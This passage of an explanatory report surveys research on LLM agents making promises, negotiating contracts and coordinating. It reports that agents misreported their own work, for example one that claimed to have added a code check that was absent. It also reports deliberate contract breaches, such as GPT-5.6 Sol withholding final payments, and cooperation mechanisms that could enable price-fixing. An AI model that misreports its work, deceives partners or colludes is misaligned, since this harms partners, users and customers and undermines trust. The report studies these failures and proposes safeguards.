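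The size of the effect also depends on how oddly two of the models behaved without messages. Lorè and colleagues used four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen 2.5 7B agents switched between the two actions every round, even though steady cooperation would usually have given them a higher payoff. Granite behaved similarly, and these two models account for most of the average improvement. The switching rate fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

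For Qwen, some of the improvement came from having any text in the prompt. When the researchers replayed its decisions, the partner's message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4 points. Larger models may not alternate like this, in which case messages would help them less.

### Promises between coworkers

Agents that share a goal still break their promises to each other, even though they gain nothing by it. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same code. The two features were compatible but usually affected the same lines. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. A pair succeeded if their changes merged and passed the tests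 for both features.

In the first version of the study, from January 2026, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both features.

The researchers read 50 of the failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's changes wouldn't exist.
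- **Commitment (32%):** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner had no way to check.
- **Communication (26%):** The agents failed to exchange something they needed, for example because one of them never answered a direct question.

In one of the commitment failures, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The agent's partner couldn't have known this, because it had no access to the agent's copy of the code.

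With only 50 attempts, these shares are rough. They also cover only failures, so they don't mean that agents broke 32% of their promises. But the reason an agent fails to deliver matters for choosing a remedy. A penalty gives a selfish agent a reason to deliver, but it would do little for an agent that wrongly believes it already has. Khatua and colleagues suggest making such promises checkable, for instance by having agents paste their code into their messages.

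Agents that could message each other spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. They succeeded no more often than agents that couldn't communicate, though most models' changes conflicted less often. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of attempts ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged code failed its tests. The more successful pairs made specific promises, such as which exact lines they would edit, and both agents confirmed them.

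In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Splitting the work is therefore not the underlying problem. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when they worked together.

### Newer models

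Better models have not closed this gap by themselves. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone solved 26 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, again half as many, and a pair using the Relic system solved 28.

In Relic, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. Once the group approves it, the software uses the rule to assign responsibilities and check the work. The lead of 28 to 26 could easily be chance. The improvement from 13 to 28 is large, but it came from the whole system, not only from better-kept promises. Relic also solved 79.1% of the full benchmark after Du and colleagues removed 183 tasks they considered broken, so this result isn't comparable with the original 25%.

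Another of their tests comes closer to separating the effect of a promise from the effect of enforcing it. Teams of new agents scored 25.4% on software correctness with no rules from earlier teams, 34.6% when they could read those rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. More than half of the improvement came from letting agents read rules they could have ignored.

Recent models still differ widely in how often they coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could coordinate by writing to a shared store. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 runs and the much smaller GPT-5-nano in 45 of 49, while Google's Pro-tier model never did. GPT-5.4-mini coordinated in 26 of 49 runs in one laboratory's software and 7 of 28 in another's. The study didn't test promises, but it suggests that neither a model's size nor its maker reliably predicts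 how it will behave, and that the software around the model can affect the result.

### A test that a designer can run

The swap makes a good test because a designer can change how much an agent gains by cheating. Two agents negotiate the swap in messages, and then each decides whether to deliver. The software should record what each agent privately plans, what it promises, and what it does in separate fields.

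| Plan and promise | Promise and action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The agent was honest throughout |
| Same | Different | It changed course after promising |
| Different | Different | It planned to break its promise and did |
| Different | Same | It planned to break its promise but kept it |

The software should also record how much each broken promise harmed the other agent. Otherwise, agents like Llama's thrifty diners would look as bad as cheats. The designer should leave out the question about the private plan in half of the runs to see whether asking it makes agents less honest.

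The designer can vary *g*, the number of points that an agent gains by keeping its goods when the other delivers, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The prisoner's dilemma above has *g* = 50, and other values to try include −50, 10 and 200. With *g* = −50, an agent that expects its partner to deliver does best by delivering too.

| Broken promises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Common even at −50 | The agent makes mistakes, or doubts that its partner will deliver |
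| Rare at first, but more common as *g* rises | The agent weighs its promise against the gain |
| Common at every positive *g* | The promise has little influence on the agent |
| Rare at every *g* | The agent keeps its word, at least for gains of this size |

The range should include gains as large as those in the real deals, because an agent may keep small promises and break big ones, as one of the trained Diplomacy agents did. In some runs, the agents should know that the swap is their last. The prompts should use the instructions that the agents will have in practice, since an order to maximize the payoff, which both of Shi and colleagues' experiments used, may encourage cheating.

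The experiment should pair each model with the others as well as with itself. Three models from different providers make six kinds of pair, or nine if it matters who speaks first, and the designer should compare the two sides' payoffs in each. To test whether a model responds to promises, the designer can replace its partner with a simple program that promises to deliver its goods in some runs and says it will keep them in others. A model that delivers equally often in both cases is inclined to deliver regardless of what its partner says.

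This test would cost around $70 at the average price per call in *When Agents Lie*, for which Shi and colleagues made about 504,000 model calls at an estimated cost of $1,685. Running each combination of four values of *g* and nine pairings 100 times takes 3,600 swaps, or about 22,000 calls if each agent makes one call for its plan, one for its promise and one for its action. If an agent breaks no promises in 100 independent runs, its true rate of breaking them could still be as high as 3%.

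## Making an agreement binding

Agents often break promises when they can profit from it. A designer can make an agreement binding in four main ways. Each requires certain facts to be observable and gives somebody power that both sides must trust them to use properly.

| Means of enforcement | What must be observable | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Software that permits only the agreed actions | Each action, before it takes effect | Whoever runs the software |
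| Payments that depend on actions | What each agent did, or what resulted | Whoever holds the money and decides what happened |
| Delegation to a mediator | Which agents have delegated | The mediator, which acts for them |
| Law | The agreement, the breach and the owner of each agent | The courts |

### Software that permits only the agreed actions

Software gives the strongest guarantee when it controls everything the agents can do, as with the Diplomacy contracts that restricted moves. In the swap of 50 units of A for 50 units of B, a program could hold the goods in escrow, releasing them only once it had received both agents' shares. Neither agent could then keep its own goods and take the other's. Escrow suits money, data and access rights, but a program cannot guarantee a physical action, such as a truck delivery on Friday.

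Software can also stop an agent that breaks the rules. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes limiting the resources an agent may use and terminating it automatically if it exceeds those limits. The paper notes that punishing an agent makes little sense when it exists for only one task. A financial penalty should therefore fall on the agent's owner, who could pay a deposit before the negotiation begins.

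Agents could also commit themselves by letting each other read their code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this idea and some of its risks. For example, an agent that can simulate another may find new ways to threaten it. Agents learn less from reading code when a language model makes the decisions, because its prompt doesn't reliably show what it will do.

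### Payments that depend on actions

A payment can remove the temptation to cheat without restricting anyone's actions. Suppose two agents face this prisoner's dilemma, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. They sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

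| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better either way, so two selfish agents would both cooperate and nobody would pay anything. Any payment above 1 has this effect. Both agents also have a reason to sign, since each would get only 1 without the contract.

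The payment deters defection only if the judge detects it often enough. If the judge catches defectors half the time, a payment of 1.5 has an expected value of 0.75, which is less than the gain from defecting. The detection rate would have to be above two thirds for that payment to work. A larger payment would work with a lower rate, but it would also do more harm whenever the judge blamed an innocent agent.

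### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can achieve cooperation without moving any money. Each agent in the same dilemma can choose for itself or let the mediator choose for it. The mediator announces its rule in advance: if both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. These are agent 1's payoffs:

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates itself | Agent 2 defects itself |
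|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. But the incentive is weaker than under the payment contract, because an agent that expects the other to defect gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer delegating.

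The mediator's exact rule matters because, if it cooperated for anyone who delegated, an agent could stay out, defect and collect 3 from a partner that had delegated. The mediator also needs control over the agents' actions. In the swap, it would have to hold the agents' goods or have authority to ship them, and both owners would have to trust it to follow its announced rule.

### Which mechanisms LLM agents can use

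*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, compared payment contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that need no binding commitment: repetition, in which the same agents keep playing each other, and reputation, in which agents meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before.

One theorem covers all four mechanisms. If everyone prefers some other outcome to a game's equilibrium, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium too. For repetition and reputation, this holds as long as another round is likely enough. The full result for reputation also requires agents to see the records of their partners' earlier partners. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the better outcome. For example, if everyone expects the others to reject a contract and defect, nobody gains by behaving differently.

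To see what agents would actually do, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. The models played every combination of opponents in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are those in the example above.
- **Public goods:** Three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, as in the earlier game of the same name.
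- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves:

1. Each agent proposes a contract or a mediator. A contract sets an amount for each action, which the player taking that action either pays to the others or receives from them. A mediator's rule states what it will do for each number of agents that delegate.
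2. Each agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The one with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Agents then decide whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign. With a mediator, each agent decides whether to delegate.
4. Agents that haven't delegated choose their own actions.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, rescaled to this scale.

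| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **All four games** | **0.072** | **0.587** | **0.695** | **0.801** |

Contracts did better than mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, the only game with three players. In the other games, the two performed about equally well. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating was in their interest. If the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, a single holdout can block cooperation, as under a unanimity rule, and a holdout is more likely in a larger group.

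Reputation did worst, at 0.321 when agents saw only their partner's recent games and 0.227 when they also saw the records of earlier partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's history means. Tewolde also cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might do better if agents first agreed on what counts as good behavior.

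In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, the score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.021 with no mechanism. A designer whose users choose capable models therefore has less reason to prefer contracts to mediation than the first scores suggest.

The rise from 0.072 to 0.801 shows that agents can often write, select and respond to a contract that makes cooperation in each agent's own interest. It doesn't measure the value of talking, since the agents submitted amounts, votes and signatures without conversing, and talk alone would not have changed the payoffs.

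A binding contract can also transfer money in ways that hurt a signer. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, below the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes, although its payoff varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The threshold check described earlier should therefore also cover a contract's payments.

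### Contracts that agents negotiate in conversation

CoopEval's contracts were short lists of numbers. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents work out terms in conversation and compared several ways of recording and enforcing them. Their test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a 4 × 4 board of mostly red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's help to cross the board. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left.

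In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Without contracts, the models failed to make 32% of promised payments on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures may have been accidental, since a player could run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract before the game began. They tried three kinds:

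- **Squares, in code:** The players discuss which squares each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns their agreement into a JSON list, and both players must accept it. The software then transfers the chips automatically. If a player doesn't have the chip it owes, its score becomes zero.
- **Squares, in natural language:** The players discuss the same question, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. Before each move, the judge rereads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If so, the software transfers the chip.
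- **Points, in code:** The players agree on how many points each will give the other if it reaches the goal, up to 20. The judge writes this up as JSON, both players accept it, and the software transfers the points at the end.

Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

| | No contract | Squares, in code | Squares, in natural language | Points, in code |
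|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Both players reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Players accepted the contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Only the coded contracts for squares made a clear difference, and only for three of the six models. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.72 to 0.88, Qwen3-235B's from 0.66 to 0.90 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.52 to 0.82. The other three models had already scored at least 0.84, and their scores changed by no more than 0.02.

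A second version of the game suggests that enforcement caused much of the improvement. When the players could swap chips immediately, leaving no promise to break, the same contracts raised the efficiency ratio only from 0.81 to 0.84. If a designer can have both sides deliver at once, a contract may add little.

**Why natural language did worse.** On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, contracts in both formats covered about 2.6 squares per game, but four were necessary, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game. Those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4, and often gave the existing contract as a reason not to trade. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. Misreading by the judge doesn't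 explain the poor results, since it made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved.

An explicit list may make it easier to see which squares the deal leaves out, though Wyse and colleagues didn't test this. Ordinary code could check whether the contract covers everything the joint plan requires and show the agents what is missing.

Promising points did little. A promise gives the other player a reason to help, but it doesn't transfer any chips, and the number of points has to be large enough. In one negotiation, GPT-4.1 proposed that each player give the other 10 points for reaching the goal. On a board where each needs two of the other's chips, a player loses 10 points by helping, so the promised reward only offsets the loss.

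On half the boards, the red player could reach the goal alone and the blue player could not. Coded contracts for squares raised the blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the red player's. Both players did better than they would have alone in only 6% of these games, and in no more than 10% with any kind of contract. The red player often had nothing to gain from the contracts it signed, although it could have asked for points in return for its help.

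### Contracts in an uncertain world

In CT-Bench, the agents could see the whole board before they signed, but real contracts have to deal with events that nobody can predict. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) had a customer and a caterer negotiate 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices could rise, food could spoil and some supplies might not arrive. Only the caterer could see these problems, and nothing enforced the contract.

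The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote contracts in ordinary language, and a separate model translated the terms into a form that software could evaluate. Across six environments with different levels of uncertainty, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but about 15% of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides.

Uncertainty was the main reason contracts failed to benefit both sides. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most uncertain environments, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other.

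The researchers also tested a simple program that followed the time-based concession formula described earlier, did not share its private information, and used rough cost estimates. The language models tended to reach worse contracts than this program, and the gap widened as uncertainty increased. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many different minimum targets and kept the best contracts, while they averaged the models' contracts.

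The agents' contracts lacked obvious contingency clauses. None let the caterer substitute another dish, deliver missing items later or accept a smaller payment after a shortfall, and none let one side stop performing if the other broke the contract. The agents added contingency clauses when prompted, but this barely improved the chance that the caterer could fulfill the contract. Such a clause helps only if it fits the risks of the particular deal.

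In a separate test, the models played under 180 ready-made contracts against programs, including one that kept its side of the deal until the other side broke it. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games against this program, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It earned 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a customer that tried to comply.

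As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of these games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program designed to comply still broke it in 3%, because some contracts became impossible to fulfill. In one game, Claude kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped.

The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to comply was 95% as when it was 55%, so difficulty doesn't explain their behavior. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

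The prompts had told the models to maximize their own payoff. Adding an instruction not to break the contract first, or telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A developer can easily add such wording to its own agent's prompt, but the other side can't see or control that prompt. The wording also cost the caterers a good deal of profit, which gives their owners a reason to leave it out. Escrow would address the customers' most common breach, withholding the last payment, because software would already hold that money when the food arrived.

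### Gaps, renegotiation and paid exit

Strict enforcement makes gaps in a contract more costly, because an agent that can't leave must take the loss if an unforeseen shortage makes delivery ruinous. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) say that listing every possible event in the contract is often impractical. They propose letting either party leave by paying the other a penalty set in the contract.

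Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver 500 units at $8 each, and the buyer can resell them for $9. The units normally cost the supplier $7 each, but there is a 25% chance of a shortage that raises the cost to $17. The supplier will know the cost before it delivers. These are the expected gains with no way out and with an exit fee of $600:

| | No exit | Exit for $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | −$750 | $225 |
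| Buyer | $500 | $525 |
| Total | −$250 | $750 |

If the supplier could not exit the contract, it would earn $500 in normal times but lose $4,500 in a shortage, so it should refuse the contract. Changing the price wouldn't help, because it only moves money between the two sides, and their combined expected gain is negative. With a $600 exit fee, the supplier delivers in normal times and pays the fee in a shortage, and both sides expect to gain.

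This example illustrates a general result in Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. Letting agents leave a contract by paying a penalty can make a deal worthwhile for both sides when no fully binding contract could.

A clause that cancels the deal in a shortage would avoid the same losses, but the buyer would have to verify the shortage. With an exit fee, nobody has to check why the supplier left. If the supplier left for a better price elsewhere, the buyer would still receive $600 instead of the $500 it expected to earn. A fee below $500 would leave the buyer worse off when the supplier left, and one above $1,500 would make the contract unattractive to the supplier.

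Agents may also delay leaving an agreement because, if both want to get out, whichever leaves first pays the fee and the other collects it. *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) found that the option to leave raised all parties' expected payoffs despite this strategic delay.

Renegotiation is more flexible than a fixed fee, because the parties can respond to what has happened. But it needs both sides' consent, and an agent that has already paid or delivered is in a weak position, because the other side can demand better terms before doing its part. An exit fee makes a threat to leave less credible. In normal times, the supplier in the example would give up $500 and pay $600 by leaving, so the buyer has little reason to believe it will.

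A protocol that allows renegotiation should treat each change as a new proposal that identifies the contract it would replace. The old terms should stay in force until both sides accept the new ones. Neither CT-Bench nor the catering study allowed agents to renegotiate, so they provide no evidence on how well LLM agents would do it.

### How far the law binds users

The law can hold users to deals they never read. Under Ohio's statute on automated transactions (reproduced in the legal database Trellis), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so a user may be able to challenge a deal on other grounds.

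The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), written by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template for national laws and has legal force only where a country enacts it. It covers contracts that involve AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). It applies to both forming and carrying out contracts, including with systems that don't always behave the same way. Separate articles deal with who is responsible for a system's actions and with unexpected actions.

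Businesses can also settle some of these questions in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

To enforce an agreement legally, a party needs a reliable record of it, evidence of the breach and the identity of the agent's owner. An acceptance that refers to an exact offer helps with the record, but Agent2Agent doesn't carry the owner's identity, so the negotiation protocol would have to add it. Legal action is also slow and expensive, so a deposit or escrow is usually more practical for a dispute over a few dollars.

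### Binding deals against outsiders

Stronger enforcement can also make harmful agreements more reliable. Two sellers that agree to keep prices high face a prisoner's dilemma, because each could win customers by undercutting the other. A payment contract would remove that temptation, and their customers would pay more.

CoopEval includes a version of this problem in the traveler's dilemma, whose background story has two sellers choosing prices, with the cheaper one gaining market share. The cooperative outcome is for both to choose the highest price. Contracts raised the agents' score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71, but the sellers' success would be price-fixing to their customers. The prompts mentioned only numbers and points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have refused to fix prices knowingly.

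Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can become collusion and recommend caution in using their results. Tewolde adds that evaluators should check who benefits and who loses, rather than assume that more cooperation is safer. The group is now studying whether these mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude. Tewolde also proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, with its requirements, test results and known safety failures.

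Whoever enforces agents' contracts is in the best position to prevent collusion. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but escrow software will enforce any terms it can read unless its operator adds a check. The operator could refuse contracts between competitors that set prices or divide up customers, and keep records for regulators to inspect. A contract is easier to check when it is a short list of payments and actions than when it is a long conversation.

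## Comparing structured protocols with free discussion

To find out whether a protocol improves deals, a researcher has to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. This is difficult because replacing conversation with formal messages often changes the agents' instructions, memory and scoring as well.

### What a fair test compares

A full test needs four versions of each task:

- **No communication:** Each agent acts on what it already knows.
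- **Free discussion:** Agents write whatever they like, up to a message limit.
- **Structured messages:** Agents use typed offers and acceptances in a fixed order, but no software checks that they follow the rules.
- **Structured messages with enforcement:** The rules are the same, and software rejects any message that breaks them.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Free discussion and no communication | Whether talking helps |
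| Structured messages and free discussion | Whether message types and an explicit acceptance step help |
| Enforcement and structured messages alone | Whether rejecting faulty messages helps |

Two agents dividing goods can't agree without communicating, so a simple rule such as an even split is a better baseline for them than no communication. Here, enforcement covers only the messages agents send. Enforcing the finished deal changes what agents earn by breaking it, as CoopEval's contracts did, so it needs a separate comparison.

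The structured and free-discussion versions should have the same models, private information, memory, turn limit and hints. Otherwise, a researcher could credit the message format with a gain that came from a prompt mentioning trades. *Diversity Without Fidelity* includes useful controls for this kind of mistake. Its agents' negotiations ended differently when the agents kept private notes with fields about the negotiation. When the agents instead got more room to write, notes with generic fields, or free-form notes, all 15 runs with each change ended as they had without notes, so neither extra thinking nor filling in a form explains the difference.

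Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- **Agreement rate:** The share of negotiations that end in a deal.
- **Efficiency ratio:** Researchers should report this for completed deals and for all negotiations. If no deal is worth zero, a protocol that closes half its negotiations at 0.95 averages only 0.475 overall, far below one that closes all of them at 0.80.
- **Deals below threshold:** A high agreement rate can hide these, as it did in the catering experiment by Sajja and Zimmermann.
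- **Fairness:** How evenly the parties share the benefits.
- **Cost:** Time and all the text the models generate, including private reasoning and rejected messages. The message format also matters here, since Zhu and colleagues found that long JSON messages took almost as long as conversation.

One measure of fairness is Jain's index, which Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, use for agents that share a resource. If *x*ᵢ is party *i*'s result as a share of the best it could get, the index for *n* parties is

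(Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n* × Σ*x*ᵢ²)

The index equals 1 when all the shares are the same and 1/*n* when one of the *n* parties gets everything. In the two-good example, each agent can get at most 300, so a deal worth 240 to one and 120 to the other gives shares of 0.8 and 0.4 and an index of 0.9.

### The Albayaydh and Zhao experiment

Albayaydh and Zhao compared three of the four versions, omitting the one without communication. Their standard task is the two-good example, and they also prepared variants with different values, for ten tasks in total.

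In the free version, agents heard only that they should negotiate a division both found acceptable. In the structured version, they received the message schema described earlier. The third version added a program that read each message before the other agent did. The program was designed to:

1. Compare the message with the schema and the rules of the protocol.
2. Return a message that broke a firm rule to its sender, with an explanation of the error.
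3. Deliver a message that looked like a mistake, but attach a warning.
4. Record every message and decision.

Some of these rules are questionable. The program attaches a warning to every ordinary concession, because it flags any offer that is worse for its sender than the one they made before. A firm rule also forbids an agent from making two such offers in a row without giving a reason code. None of the listed rules compares a deal with an agent's threshold, so the program can't stop an agent from accepting a loss.

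The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, two small models that are now old, and each agent always faced another running the same model. Each combination of model and version had 30 trials.

| Model | Version | Agreement rate | Efficiency, all trials | Efficiency, completed deals | Standard deviation, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free | 90.0% | 0.678 | 0.753 | 0.102 |
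| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured, checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free | 93.3% | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured, checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

### Agreements that the software missed

Much of the difference in agreement rates came from the scoring, so the rates are weak evidence that structure prevents failed negotiations. Software could read a deal directly from the JSON in the structured versions, but had to search the text for certain words and patterns in the free version.

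An earlier run of the free version with Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement rate of only 70%. Albayaydh and Zhao corrected the software, reran the trials and got 90%. They read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one of these, the agent had written ACCEPT on the same line as the terms, but the software looked for it on its own line. The third was the case in which an agent accepted its own counteroffer. The true rate was therefore about 97%, or 29 out of 30. They didn't report a similar check of Llama 4 Scout's two failures.

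Software can also make the opposite mistake and record a deal that nobody made, because a price mentioned in free dialogue isn't always an offer, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out. Checking only the recorded failures would miss these false agreements, so a researcher should also read a sample of the recorded deals. Another option is to ask both agents separately, after the talks, what they agreed to, and count a deal only if their answers match. Agents in the structured versions should be asked the same question so that every negotiation is scored the same way.

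### What 30 trials can show

Even without the correction, the difference in agreement rates could easily be chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 30 free negotiations and all 30 structured ones ended in agreement. Fisher's exact test asks how often three failures, placed at random among the 60 trials, would be divided this unevenly. The chance that all three land in the free version is

(30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.119

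If the two versions had the same failure rate, all three failures would be as likely to occur in the structured version as in free discussion, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.24. For Llama 4 Scout it is about 0.49. With the corrected count of 29 for Llama 3.1 8B, there is no evidence of a difference. A perfect score in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Reliably distinguishing agreement rates of 90% and 97% would take roughly 200 trials per version.

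The efficiency results are stronger for one of the models. Llama 4 Scout's completed deals improved from 0.761 to 0.835, a gain of 0.074. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.093²/28 + 0.066²/30) ≈ 0.021

The gain is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 0.005 with a standard error of 0.034, so a gain of 0.07 is still possible. The difference between the two models' gains is about 1.7 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish that structure helps one model more than the other.

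It is also unclear which part of the structured version helped. The schema requires a separate share for each good, which may have encouraged agents to treat the goods differently instead of splitting everything evenly. The exact prompts are in the supplementary code, not the paper. A control that asked agents to consider each good separately but let them write freely would help settle this.

Three of the efficiency scores, 0.753, 0.758 and 0.761, are close to the 0.75 that an even split earns in the standard task, where each agent values its preferred good at 2. But 0.75 is only a rough benchmark for judging whether those agents gained from negotiating, because the values varied between trials. An even split scores 0.67 if each agent values its preferred good at 3, and 0.83 if the value is 1.5. The transcript log doesn't record which values each trial used, so nobody can calculate the exact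 benchmark from it.

Checking messages had no clear effect on average efficiency, which rose by 0.024 for one model and fell by 0.007 for the other, both less than their standard errors. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that checking made the results less variable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083, which is unlikely to be chance. But it was 0.102 in free conversation, so the checks mostly removed variation that appeared when the agents switched to structured messages. For Llama 4 Scout, the drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance.

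Albayaydh and Zhao planned to count how often the program intervened and how often this changed the result, but they reported neither figure. They also didn't measure how much time or how many tokens the program used.

### A perfect score and a failed task

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction, but only with structured, checked messages. In this type of auction, an agent does best to bid its true value. For example, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90.

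Both models gave the item to the right agent in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout always won with the correct bid of 90, while Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and were correct only once. The efficiency ratio doesn't distinguish the two models, because any bid above 65 would have won. With closer valuations, the same bidding errors could have given the item to the wrong agent.

The three-party task mentioned earlier provides no evidence about the effect of structure. Three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had six rounds to agree unanimously on how to divide five tasks. They succeeded in one of 24 trials. The researchers used up their daily allowance of model calls before they could run the structured versions. Those runs could not have tested the effect of structure anyway, because a programming error gave the agents the same instructions to reply in JSON in all three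 versions. The low success rate shows only that this task, as implemented, was too hard for the model.

### Finding a meeting time

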